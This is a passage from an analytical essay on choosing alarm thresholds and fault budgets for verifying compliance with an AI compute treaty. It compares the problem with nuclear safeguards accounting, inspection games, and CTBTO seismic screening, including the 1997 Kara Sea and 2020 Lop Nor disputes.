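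Astronomers who search for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as merging black holes, already divide an allowance this way among several search programs that run on the same data. According to LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Data Analysis*, a guide for users of their alerts, a candidate counts as significant if chance would produce one like it no more than once in six months. LIGO's *Alerts thresholds and trials factor documents needs more clarity*, a complaint that readers of the guide couldn't tell which figures were totals, explains that this limit applies to each program and comes from dividing a total allowance of one false alarm a month. For less significant alerts, each program may use the guide's full limit of two a day, so the total is larger. A treaty would need to state whether its allowance applies to each test or to all of them together, and how the parties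 will divide it again if they add a test.

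## Can a cheater hide inside the tolerated error rate?

The inspected state will help negotiate the thresholds, so it will know them. If up to 37 flags a day count as routine and a compliant fleet averages 20, a violation could add a few flags on most days without causing an alarm. How much secret work the state could do this way depends on how long the work takes and how precisely the verifier knows the flag rate of a compliant fleet.

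### The case for deterrence

Cankaya's proposal of June 2026, the working draft that raised the problem of stray cosmic rays, is fairly optimistic about this. It assumes that a cheating state wants to look compliant and so has to keep its cheating secret. The cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call such an opponent a covert adversary. An openly hostile attacker can try again after every failure, but a covert one loses its cover the first time it fails to stay hidden. Cheating is therefore a bad bet when:

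chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose a state would lose four times as much from being caught as it would gain from a successful secret run, and a run that is caught gains it nothing. The run stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes 20%. The verifier can reach that figure by combining weak layers of evidence, if the layers fail independently. Three layers that each have a 10% chance of catching the run have a 27% chance together.

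The state may know its chances of success better than the verifier does. Cankaya points out that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a copy of the monitoring equipment and then use only the methods that worked reliably. The verifier would then face the attempts most likely to succeed.

The deterrence argument requires relatively few checks if the verifier samples work at random, because catching one violation is enough. If a share *p* of the work breaks the rules, and a check always detects a violation in the work it examines, then the chance that *n* random checks all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and 3,000 checks, the chance is 5%. So if 3,000 checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 0.1% of the work. This is the same 3/*n* rule that applied to false alarms.

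The number of checks hardly depends on the size of the fleet. The IAEA gives a formula for choosing sample sizes in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022):

*n* = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*))

Here *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number of bad ones the inspector wants to be able to catch, and *β* is the acceptable chance of missing them all. If 0.1% of chips are in violation and the acceptable chance of missing them all is 5%, the formula gives 2,783 checks for a fleet of 20,000 chips, 2,974 for the reference fleet of 200,000, and 2,994 for a fleet of 2 million.

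But a treaty limits the amount of computation, and 0.1% of a bigger fleet is more chips. A run on 5,000 chips uses 2.5% of the reference fleet, so the verifier would need about 120 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of those chips. In a fleet of 2 million, the same run uses 0.25%, and the verifier would need about 1,200 checks for the same chance.

The formula also assumes that measurement error is negligible, so that a check on a violating chip always fails. If a disguise lets nine out of ten violating chips pass, 3,000 clean checks show only that violations are below about 1%.

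### When honest work fails too

Two readers of the draft raised a deeper objection. The deterrence argument works if a failed check means cheating, but honest work will also fail some checks. One reader argued that the proposal's "inspector agents", AI programs that would judge whether a piece of work was allowed, would probably flag a lot of innocent work. A cheating state could then use this record to persuade the verifier to disregard them. The other reader argued that a cheater could submit to the checks and keep its violations within the normal range of errors, while the verifier learned from false alarms to dismiss flags.

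The proposal tries to remove the noise from one kind of check by making reruns match exactly. The operator would record details such as how many requests the machine was handling at once, so that the verifier could repeat the arithmetic in the same order. The second reader accepted that this could work for inference but expected training to be much harder. If reruns match exactly, honest checks will fail very rarely and a single failure will be strong evidence. The objection seems right for the other methods, including power readings and workload classifiers.

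Suppose honest work fails one check in 1,000. A compliant fleet then produces an average of three failures in 3,000 checks. If a single failure were enough to trigger an alarm, those checks would raise one against an honest state 95% of the time. At the 3.06% false-alarm rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, the verifier should expect about 92 failures from a compliant fleet in the same number of checks.

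Factories have the same problem when they inspect batches that always contain a few defects. They use acceptance sampling, in which the inspector accepts a batch if the sample has no more than an agreed number of failures, called the acceptance number. The next table applies this method to 3,000 checks, again with one honest check in 1,000 failing. It assumes that every check on violating work fails and that failures are independent.

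| Failures accepted | False alarm with nobody cheating | Detection if 0.1% of work violates | Detection if 0.5% of work violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 85% | Nearly 100% |
| 5 | 8% | 55% | Nearly 100% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 15% | 99% |

With an acceptance number of eight, false alarms become rare, but a cheater who breaks the rules in 0.1% of the work has an 85% chance of escaping detection. The smallest violation the verifier can catch with 95% probability rises to about 0.4% of the work.

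With about 24,000 checks and an acceptance number of 36, the verifier could again detect violations in 0.1% of the work with 95% probability, with a false-alarm rate of about 1% per audit. This takes eight times as many checks as the noise-free calculation required. The verifier could make them all at once or add up the results of several smaller audits, as long as the violation lasted through all of them.

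### When a fault budget becomes an allowance

A fault budget, the agreed number of unexplained flags allowed per period, works like an acceptance number applied over time. Suppose the reference fleet averages 20 false flags a day, or 600 in 30 days, and the 30-day total has a standard deviation of about 24. A 30-day budget of 673 flags is three standard deviations above the average, and false flags alone would exceed it about once in 50 years.

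In a typical month, an honest fleet leaves 73 flags of this budget unused. If chips on a secret run add one extra flag per 1,000 chip-days, the state could run them for 73,000 chip-days a month without exceeding the budget. In 90 days, it could do nearly half of the 450,000 chip-days that a run at the illustrative limit needs. The parties would miss this cheating if they checked only whether each month was within budget.

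The room to cheat grows if the fleet becomes more reliable but the treaty's limit stays the same. Suppose better cooling and repaired chips reduce false alarms to 12 a day, or 360 a month, while the treaty still allows 673 flags a month. A full 5,000-chip run would add 150 flags a month, for a total of about 510, so the state could complete the run while staying well under the limit.

Recalculating the budget from recent months solves that problem, but a violation that grew slowly would then raise the budget. The parties could let the budget fall automatically as the record improves, and raise it only after agreeing on the innocent cause of an increase. They should also compare longer periods. A state that used up its budget three months in a row would be about 219 flags above the honest average, more than five standard deviations for a 90-day total.

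Another safeguard, and probably the best answer to the worry about dismissing flags, is to investigate some flags even when the total is within budget. Suppose a secret run adds five flags a day to the usual 20, making up a fifth of the total. If the verifier picks one flag a day at random and investigates it thoroughly, it will examine about 18 flags from the run in 90 days. Even if each of those investigations has only a one-in-ten chance of recognising the violation, there is an 85% chance that at least one will.

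The treaty also has to define what counts as an explanation, since explained flags don't use up the fault budget. The IAEA glossary warns that a nuclear plant's operator could use unverified records of waste or other losses to bring its accounts to a desired figure. A cheater could similarly use unverified repair logs and incident reports to explain away flags, so the verifier would need to check a sample of them.

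One reader of the draft worried that the inspected state would have too much influence over the fault budget and the sampling rules. The state does have a legitimate interest in both. In the draft's design, a dishonest verifier could learn one bit of confidential information by triggering a fault on purpose, so limiting faults also limits what it could learn. A state might therefore want a smaller budget for privacy, even though a larger one would protect it from false accusations.

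### A few extra flags every day

Five extra flags a day are hard to see in a daily count, because an honest fleet produces 25 or more on about one day in six. The 38-flag rule would detect the violation on only about 1% of days.

Over 100 days, however, the expected total rises from 2,000 to 2,500. If faults are independent, the standard deviation of the honest total is about 45, so the excess is about 11 standard deviations. After *T* days the comparison is:

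excess / noise = 5*T* / √(20*T*) = 1.12 × √*T*

The accumulated excess grows in proportion to time, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of time, so the excess reaches three times the noise after about a week. Cumulative-sum tests use this to detect an excess that is too small to stand out on any single day. A state that hides in the daily noise therefore has to finish quickly, but a large training run takes months.

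The result depends heavily on the flags being independent. If each pair of chips has the correlation of 0.0001 used earlier, the standard deviation of the 100-day total rises to about 205, even when the days are independent. The same 500 extra flags then put the total only 2.4 standard deviations above the average. Innocent causes that last for weeks would make the excess even harder to recognise.

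### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades, because a plant that processes plutonium as a liquid or powder never accounts for every gram. They had to decide how much missing material matters and how often they could tolerate being wrong.

The IAEA's unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in production. It is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A compute treaty would need an equivalent, and Cankaya leaves open how much secret work would matter. The examples here use 450,000 chip-days as a stand-in.

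In 1977 an advisory group recommended values for the significant quantity, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms and later included them in its glossary. Cochran, a critic of the safeguards system, adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries kept inspections less frequent than the goals for timely detection implied.

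The current system is more flexible. According to the 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary, the agency's approach to each state includes performance targets, such as the required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. The glossary describes the false-alarm probability as generally very small and gives 1% as an example.

The basic test is a material balance, calculated over a period that usually ends with a physical count of the plant's stock:

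material unaccounted for = starting stock + material received − material sent out − final stock

Suppose a plant starts with 50 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, sends out 798 kg and has 49 kg at the end. That leaves 3 kg unaccounted for. If the material comes as countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. For liquids and powders, some difference is normal because every measurement has an error. A compute verifier would have both kinds of account, since a missing chip is like a missing fuel assembly, and unexplained chip time is more like a discrepancy in the measured plutonium in a tank.

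Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, explain that the system raises an alarm when the balance exceeds two to three standard deviations of its measurement error. In a test for both losses and gains, a threshold of two standard deviations gives a false-alarm rate of about 4.6% per balance, and a threshold of three gives about 0.3%. In the example above, if the standard deviation were 2 kg, the missing 3 kg would not cause an alarm.

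A threshold at 1.65 standard deviations has a 5% false-alarm rate if the test is only for losses. A loss equal to the threshold has a 50% chance of detection, because measurement error is as likely to reduce the balance as to increase it. A loss must be twice that size, or 3.3 standard deviations, to be detected with 95% probability. The verifier can therefore detect the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) with this reliability only if the standard deviation is below about 2.4 kg.

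Large plants can't meet that standard over a whole year. Cochran estimated that the difference in a reprocessing plant's accounts is typically 0.5% to 1% of the plutonium it processes. A pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 800 kg of plutonium, would have a difference of 4 to 8 kg. Some commercial plants are ten times as large, so their difference would be 40 to 80 kg, or five to ten significant quantities. Cochran concluded that a state with a large plant could divert one significant quantity in about a month without detection, unless someone informed on it.

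His figures are a general estimate rather than the record of a particular plant, and he used them to argue that states without nuclear weapons should not have such plants. But Burr and colleagues, one of whom worked at the IAEA, agree that plants with a large throughput typically cannot detect the loss of one significant quantity with 95% probability over a period as long as a year. If we treat 40 kg as one standard deviation, the loss would have to reach 132 kg, more than 16 significant quantities, for the test to detect it with that probability.

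The IAEA calls exploiting this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The diverter relies on the uncertainty in the material balance being large enough to hide what is missing. The IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that the probability of detection is low when measurements are poor or the plant is very large.

#### Testing single items and the total

Inspectors also remeasure a random sample of items and compare the results with the operator's figures. They test each item separately, often with a threshold of three standard deviations, and also test the overall difference. For this, Burr and colleagues give the *D* statistic:

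*D* = (*N*/*n*) × sum of (operator's figure − inspector's figure)

The sum covers the *n* sampled items, and multiplying by *N*/*n* scales it up to all *N* items in the group. *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr et al., 2016) describes this second test as a check for patterns.

Suppose the operator has overstated each of 100 sampled items by half a standard deviation. The item test would probably flag none, or perhaps one. But if the errors are random and independent, the overall difference is five standard deviations from zero. A chip verifier could combine its tests in the same way, comparing each chip's power reading with its declared job and adding up the differences across a building.

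Adding up only helps with random errors. The IAEA distinguishes these from systematic errors, such as a badly calibrated scale, which stay the same over a series of measurements. If the inspector's instrument could be wrong by half a standard deviation on every item, the overall difference in the last example would be only about one standard deviation from zero.

A threshold also depends on how well the inspectors have measured these errors in the past. Burr and colleagues consider an inspector who has ten pairs of measurements from each of three earlier inspections, and whose random and systematic errors are equally large. A threshold of 1.65 estimated standard deviations is supposed to give a false-alarm rate of 5%, but with so little data there is only a 38% chance that the true rate is that low. To be 99% sure that it is, the inspector would need a threshold of 2.94, or 4.23 if the systematic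 error were four times as large as the random error.

That extra protection for honest operators also lets a dishonest operator hide more. By the earlier reasoning, a threshold of 2.94 raises the smallest loss that inspectors can detect with 95% probability from 3.3 to about 4.6 standard deviations. With more calibration data, inspectors could lower the threshold without causing more false alarms.

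#### Slow losses

A state can take a significant quantity all at once or in many small amounts over the year. The IAEA calls these abrupt and protracted diversion. Closing the accounts more often makes each balance more precise, because less material passes through the plant between counts. Frequent tests are much better at catching an abrupt loss. But Burr and colleagues report that one test at the end of the year is slightly more likely to detect a slow loss than a series of tests during the year. They suggest combining two cumulative-sum tests, one tuned to abrupt losses and the other to slow ones.

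Spreading the loss across two accounting years further reduces the chance of detection. Suppose a plant's measurements are just good enough to detect the loss of one significant quantity in a year with 95% probability. If the state takes half in each year, each loss equals the threshold and has a 50% chance of detection. If the errors in the two years are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of the losses is 75%. The state also has to wait twice as long for the full quantity, and the treaty's parties may count that delay as a partial success.

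#### What this means for a fleet of chips

The same calculation shows how much secret work could hide among the reference fleet's flags. Over 90 days, a compliant fleet averages 1,800 flags. If the flags are independent, their standard deviation is about 42, and the verifier can detect an excess of 140 flags, or 3.3 standard deviations, with 95% probability. If secret work adds one flag per 1,000 chip-days, 140 flags correspond to 140,000 chip-days, less than a third of the illustrative limit.

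Now suppose the verifier knows the honest flag rate only to within 10%. This is a systematic error, so it adds up from day to day and reaches 180 flags over the 90 days. The combined standard deviation is about 185, which raises the detectable excess to 610 flags and the secret work that could go undetected to 610,000 chip-days. That is more than a full run, so the fleet would have the same weakness as a large reprocessing plant. Watching for longer would not help much, because the systematic error grows as fast as the excess does.

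The verifier would have to know the honest rate to within about 7% to bring the hidden amount below the limit of 450,000 chip-days. In this example, measuring the honest rate precisely matters more than collecting more flags. That measurement is difficult because the state has to be compliant while the verifier makes it.

### Setting a threshold against an opponent

An inspector can use statistics to work out what a threshold can detect, but whether it deters cheating depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Game theorists study this as an inspection game. Rudolf Avenhaus and his co-authors have applied these games to nuclear safeguards, and Donald Wittman analysed arms-control verification in a similar way in 1989.

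In a simple version, a state gains *G* from a violation that goes undetected and loses *C* if the verifier catches it. If the state complies, it still loses *F* whenever there is a false alarm. *A* is the false-alarm rate per year, and *D* is now the probability of detecting a year's violation. Complying costs the state *AF* on average, and cheating brings it (1 − *D*)*G* − *DC*. Compliance is the better choice when:

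*D* ≥ (*G* + *AF*) / (*G* + *C*)

Without false alarms, this is the deterrence rule from the start of the section. The extra term, *AF*, accounts for false alarms making compliance less rewarding. A state that suffers inquiries and bad publicity even when it complies gives up less by cheating.

The verifier would want the lowest false-alarm rate that still deters violations. The table gives this rate for an illustrative annual test in which a violation raises the average score by two standard deviations (*d′* = 2). The example assumes that a false alarm harms the state half as much as a successful violation would benefit it.

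| Cost of getting caught, compared with the gain | Detection probability needed | False-alarm rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | 0.05% |
| 4 times | 20% | 0.2% |
| Equal | 51% | 2.4% |
| One third | 80% | 12% |

Harsher consequences for cheating allow a stricter alarm threshold, which means fewer false alarms. In the last row, where the consequences are mild, the harm that false alarms do to the state also matters. If they did it no harm, a detection probability of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 9% would be enough.

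The table also shows that a verifier that dismisses real alarms has to tolerate many more false ones. Suppose the penalty for getting caught is four times the gain from cheating, but the verifier accepts a false excuse for half of the violations it detects. The test then has to raise an alarm for 40% of violations to keep the effective detection rate at 20%, which raises the false-alarm rate more than fivefold, from 0.2% to 1.2% a year.

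These payoffs are all hard to know. A verifier that assumed the loss from getting caught was four times the gain from cheating, when the two were really equal, would choose a threshold that failed to deter. A state's estimate of its own gain could also change, for instance if a rival seemed close to a breakthrough.

#### Should the threshold be public?

The verifier's own payoffs matter most when it has not committed to a threshold. If it expects compliance, it has a reason to raise the threshold to avoid some false alarms. As in the simpler game earlier, the only stable outcome then includes some cheating. With the payoffs in the table's second row, and a miss 100 times as bad for the verifier as a false alarm, the state would cheat in about one year in 4,000. If the verifier publicly committed to a very slightly lower threshold, compliance would be the state's better choice every year.

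This is a strong argument for publishing thresholds, since the chance of detection deters a state only if the state believes in it. Randomising the threshold also reduces the chance of detecting a violation of fixed size. At a *d′* of 2, a fixed false-alarm rate of 2% per test gives a 48% chance of detection. If the verifier chooses at random between rates of 0.1% and 3.9%, the average false-alarm rate is still 2%, but the average chance of detection falls to 37%.

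Randomising the alarm threshold helps when the cheater can adjust the size of the violation to stay under it. If the monthly fault budget were fixed at 673 flags, a state that kept its total just under that number would never cause an alarm. If the verifier instead drew the budget secretly each month from between 650 and 696, the same state would have about a 50% chance of causing an alarm each month, and about 88% over three months. Randomising would also raise the false-alarm rate for an honest fleet to about 0.4% per month, two to three times the rate under the fixed budget.

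A secret budget also creates a political problem, because the inspected state could suspect the verifier of choosing the number after seeing the flags. To prevent this, the verifier could deposit a signed digital fingerprint of each month's number in advance and reveal the number afterwards, so that the state could check that it had not changed. Cankaya's proposal instead uses such commitments to stop the inspected state from altering its records before an audit.

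The verifier can get much of the same benefit by publishing the threshold and keeping the choice of checks secret. Cankaya's design records evidence about all the work and selects random samples only afterwards, so the state cannot know which work the verifier will examine. The parties could openly negotiate the acceptance number, the false-alarm rate and the number of checks, and only the selection would be random.

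## How does the nuclear test ban sort natural events from possible explosions?

The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests has a problem more like the chip verifier's than nuclear inspectors do. Inspectors check a plant's accounts a few times a year, while the organisation's instruments pick up thousands of signals a day, nearly all with innocent causes. Its staff have sorted these signals for more than 25 years, and they and outside researchers have published error rates for each stage of the process.

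The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. In the meantime, a preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, runs the monitoring network. The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 (Floyd, 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). About half of the planned facilities are seismic stations, which record waves in the ground. The others record sound in the oceans, record low-frequency sound in the air, or test air samples for radioactive material. Only radioactive material can prove that an explosion was nuclear, since a large chemical blast produces similar seismic waves.

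### From a tremor to a list of events

Suppose a small tremor occurs in Central Asia. Its waves reach a seismic station mixed with background noise. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, describes the standard detector, which compares the signal's average size over a short period with its average over a longer one:

ratio = short-term average / long-term average

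The ratio stays near 1 in steady noise and jumps when a wave arrives. The computer logs a detection if the ratio passes a threshold. A detection, the nearest equivalent of a flag on one chip, shows only that something unusual happened at one station.

Many stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. Adding the sensors' readings, with delays that line up the wave's arrival at each one, strengthens the signal and partly cancels the noise. In theory, an array of *n* sensors can detect signals √*n* times weaker than a single sensor can, or four times weaker with 16 sensors, though Kitov notes that the real gain is smaller. The delays also show the wave's direction and its slowness, a measure of how long it took to cross the array. Slowness helps to estimate how far away the wave started.

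Next, a program called Global Association looks for detections at different stations that could have come from a single source. It divides the Earth into cells and works out when waves from an event in each cell would reach each station. It then groups detections whose times, directions and strengths are consistent with one event.

The data centre in Vienna produces three automatic lists of events. The first comes out within an hour. The computer then requests recordings from auxiliary stations. The second list, issued within four hours, adds these recordings and the slower signals that travel through the air. The third, issued within six hours, adds any late data, and human analysts work from it.

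Procopio, Young and Lewis analysed the data centre's records from 1999 to 2009 in *Using Machine Learning to Improve the Efficiency and Effectiveness*. The table converts their totals to daily averages.

| Stage | Average per day |
|---|---|
| Detections at single stations | 12,600 |
| Events on the third automatic list | 118 |
| Automatic events that analysts accepted | 55 |
| Events that analysts added | 9 |
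| Events in the reviewed bulletin | 64 |

Only 9% of the detections became part of an automatic event. Procopio and colleagues say this is intentional, because missing an important detection is far worse than logging a false one. The network's stations can be sensitive because the next stage discards any detection that no other station supports. Kitov's own method goes further and sets each station's threshold to allow one detection a minute.

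### What the analysts change

Analysts examine every event on the third list. They reject false events, correct arrival times, and fix events the program wrongly merged or split. They also search the recordings for events the program missed.

An event on land must meet a published definition to enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin, the data centre's main product. At least three primary seismic stations must have detected it, and its measurements must have a combined weight of at least 4.6. An arrival time has a weight of 1, and an array's measurements of direction and slowness add 0.4 each, so one array can contribute 1.8. Three arrays can therefore give 5.4, enough to meet the definition. Two arrays can give 3.6, which passes the looser limit of 3.55 for automatic events, but the event would still need a third station and more weight to enter the analysts' bulletin.

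The looser limit creates a lot of work. Procopio and colleagues found that 85% of the two-station events and 79% of the three-station events on the third list never reached the reviewed bulletin. They suggested the program might be building too many marginal events.

Analysts also keep a fuller list, the Late Event Bulletin, which includes real events that don't meet the definition. Ali and Alamneh's *Evaluating the Contribution of Scanning Processes* reports that this list gained 1,019,870 events from 2000 to 2024, while the reviewed bulletin gained 815,005. So the analysts judged about a fifth of the events on the fuller list to be real but too poorly recorded for the reviewed bulletin.

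### Errors in the automatic lists

From 1999 to 2009, analysts rejected 53% of the events on the third automatic list. They also built 13% of the events in the reviewed bulletin themselves, because the program had missed them. *Insights on Manually Added Events by IDC Analysts* (Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that analysts had added about 20% of the events in the fuller bulletin by hand. Ali and Alamneh give a range of 17% to 21%. Most of the added events were below magnitude 4.

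Kitov gives a less favourable figure: only about 60% of reviewed events began on the automatic list. The studies' figures may differ because they match events differently. An analyst who rebuilds an event from scratch gives it a new identification number, so matching by number would count it as missed even if the program had found most of its signals.

Procopio and colleagues tried to remove false events automatically with a random forest, the same kind of program that Rahman and Tajdari used on chips. It used 18 features of each event and classified 83% of events correctly. They concluded that this was not accurate enough, because the program might discard a real event of interest.

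Adding a second program, NET-VISA, to find missed events has worked better. All the analysts have used it since January 2018. It scores a possible event by comparing the probability that the event caused the detections with the probability that they were noise or echoes of something else. The score also depends on where earthquakes have happened before. A secret explosion could happen where earthquakes are rare, so the program gives every place on Earth some chance of an event. In a trial on 2013 data, North Korea's third nuclear test scored 821.5, and its unusual location lowered the score by only about 13.

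When the developers chose how much past data NET-VISA should learn from, they treated a false event as one-tenth as bad as a missed one. Choosing that ratio was easier than choosing one for treaty violations would be, because a false event at this stage wastes only an analyst's time.

From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA found 86% of the events in the reviewed bulletin and the older program found 70%, so NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many. However, 53% of the events NET-VISA listed had no match in the bulletin, compared with 56% for the older program. Some of NET-VISA's unmatched events were real but did not meet the definition. The comparison is slightly circular, because analysts were already using NET-VISA's suggestions to build the bulletin. But NET-VISA also did better on the 2013 data, which analysts had reviewed years before they had the program.

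A comparison of 1,200-day periods before and after the change found 4.6% more events in the fuller bulletin, or about seven more a day. Finding them took analysts extra work. In an early trial, they checked 116 extra candidates from three days of data, of which 42 were real and six met the definition for the reviewed bulletin.

Analysts also make mistakes, so the data centre has started to test them. *A comparison of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletins with a baseline* (Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues, 2025) describes a September 2024 exercise that compared three randomly chosen bulletins with an experienced team's version and counted missed and extra events.

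### Recognising an earthquake

Once an event is in the reviewed bulletin, a computer checks whether it can rule out an explosion. The simplest evidence is depth. Nobody can place a nuclear device 10 km underground in practice, so an event that is clearly deeper than that must be natural. Some of the energy from an underground source travels up, bounces off the surface and reaches distant stations after the direct wave. The delay between the two increases with the depth of the source, from less than half a second at 1 km to roughly three seconds at 10 km.

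The depth test rules out an explosion only if the event is deeper than 10 km after allowing for the uncertainty in the estimate. It therefore cannot remove a shallow earthquake from the list of possible explosions. Mistaking a shallow explosion for a deep earthquake would be much worse, because the explosion would be dropped from the list.

The second test compares two magnitudes. The body-wave magnitude (*mb*) measures waves that travel through the Earth's interior and oscillate about once a second. The surface-wave magnitude (*Ms*) measures slower waves that travel along the surface and take about 20 seconds per cycle. An explosion is a brief outward push from a small space, which produces strong body waves but relatively weak surface waves. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, usually over a larger area and for longer, which generates stronger surface waves. A shallow earthquake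 therefore tends to have a higher *Ms* than an explosion with the same *mb*.

In 2012, the seismologists Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers proposed the line *Ms* = *mb* − 0.64. They had re-examined the older line because North Korea's early tests produced stronger surface waves than seismologists expected from explosions. Under their rule, an event with an *mb* of 4.5 looks like an earthquake if its *Ms* is clearly above 3.86. The surface waves from a small event may be too weak for this test.

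### Four labels for an event

In *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham explain how the data centre combines the tests and report 25 years of results. They based their expected shares on data from 2012 to 2024, when the network was nearly complete. The reviewed bulletin contained about 99 events a day in those years, so each percentage point in the table represents roughly one event a day.

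| Label | Rule | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Not considered | *mb* below 3.5 | 35% |
| Insufficient data | *mb* of 3.5 or more, but the computer could not calculate any test score | 19% |
| Screened out | At least one score indicates a source other than a nuclear explosion | 32% |
| Not screened out | The computer calculated at least one score, and none indicates another source | 14% |

"Not screened out" means that the available tests failed to rule out an explosion, as they would for many shallow earthquakes and mine blasts, so the label is not an accusation. At these rates, about 66,000 events received it from 2012 to 2024. The only known nuclear tests in that period were four by North Korea. Even if all four received the label, they made up about one in 16,000 of the events with it.

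A single favourable score is enough to screen an event out, so a test that sometimes mistakes an explosion for an earthquake could screen out an explosion. The computer also calculates a score from the ratio between compressional (P) and shear (S) waves at nearby stations, because earthquakes tend to produce stronger shear waves. The data centre still stores this score, but Villagrán and colleagues report that the treaty's technical working group decided not to use it for screening because it increased the chance of screening out an explosion.

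The screening tests work best on large events. The share of events screened out rises from about 45% just above magnitude 3.5 to 95% for the largest events. Between magnitudes 3.5 and 4, 38% of events have insufficient data. A secret nuclear test would most likely be small, so it would probably fall in the range where screening is weakest.

### Leaving the judgement to states

The data centre supplies data, bulletins and screening results, but the treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to the states. Their experts can apply their own tests and add national intelligence. States don't seem to rely much on the official screening. Villagrán and colleagues count 117 subscriptions to the reviewed bulletin but only 15 to the version without the screened-out events, and note that the data centre's training courses do not cover screening.

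Once the treaty is in force, it encourages a state that suspects a violation to seek an explanation first. The state can ask the other state directly, and that state must answer within 48 hours. It can also ask through the Executive Council of 51 member states, which forwards the request within 24 hours. Such a request is the first point in this process that resembles an alarm in a compute treaty, because a government has to respond.

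A state can also request an on-site inspection, with or without asking for clarification first. The request may rely on the monitoring network, lawfully gathered national intelligence, or both. The council must decide within 96 hours, and approval requires votes from at least 30 of its 51 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. In 1963, negotiators could not agree on an annual quota of inspections. Under the 1996 treaty, an approved inspection can cover an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres that is no more than 50 km across at any point. If the council considers a request frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations.

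### The Kara Sea, 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded a tremor of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. US intelligence had already noticed activity at the test site. American officials suspected a nuclear test and asked Russia for an explanation.

Independent seismologists placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 km from the test site. They also found a smaller tremor in the same area a few hours later, a pattern more typical of an earthquake than an explosion. In November, the Central Intelligence Agency released the conclusions of a panel of outside experts, which found that the event was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site.

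The suspicion came from combining two weak pieces of evidence, activity at the site and a nearby tremor. Each would be more likely if Russia had tested a weapon, so together they looked fairly convincing, but they supported each other only if they came from the same place. A chip verifier could make the same mistake by combining high power readings in one building with strange network traffic in another.

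Governments can also disagree about the same tremor within hours. After North Korea's sixth nuclear test, in September 2017, China's earthquake agency described a magnitude 3.4 event there as a "suspected explosion". The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* reported that Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, thought it was probably not man-made. He compared it to an apparent collapse that had occurred minutes after the test.

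### Lop Nor, 2020

The second dispute began in February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large cavity so that it shakes the surrounding rock less. China called the accusation "completely groundless" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

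Floyd responded the same day that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at that time, and that later analysis had not changed that finding. On 17 February another US official, Christopher Yeaw, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event, and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

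In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said the network had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 UTC. They were far below about 500 tonnes of TNT, the level at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, so the data alone could not show the cause. Both statements can be true, because a signal may be too weak to look like an explosion and also too weak to rule one out. But the first statement sounded much more reassuring and did not mention that the network had recorded anything.

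Under the published rules, the data centre's routine process could not settle the matter. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese policy institute JIIA, reports that only the station in Kazakhstan detected the events, so they could not meet the three-station definition. Even if they had entered the reviewed bulletin, a magnitude of 2.75 would have put them in the "not considered" group.

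The best independent analysis came from NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests. It found that the compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, which is consistent with an explosion. But it warned that an earthquake can produce the same pattern, especially in data from a single station. Liang reports that NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the US claim. The location is also uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at the Lop Nor test site, while JIIA notes that the CTBTO's coordinates are more than 100 km away.

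Decoupling makes the claim hard to disprove. According to JIIA, NORSAR estimated that the signal matched an ordinary explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes, although its head of seismology, Ben Dando, told NPR it could be tens of tons. Liang cites a 2012 US National Academies report which found that decoupling a test by setting it off in a rock cavity could reduce its apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40. If the test was decoupled, an estimate of 3 to 15 tonnes means the real explosion could have been 60 to 600 tonnes. The weak signal fits both a hidden test and a small earthquake, so by itself it is only modest evidence for either.

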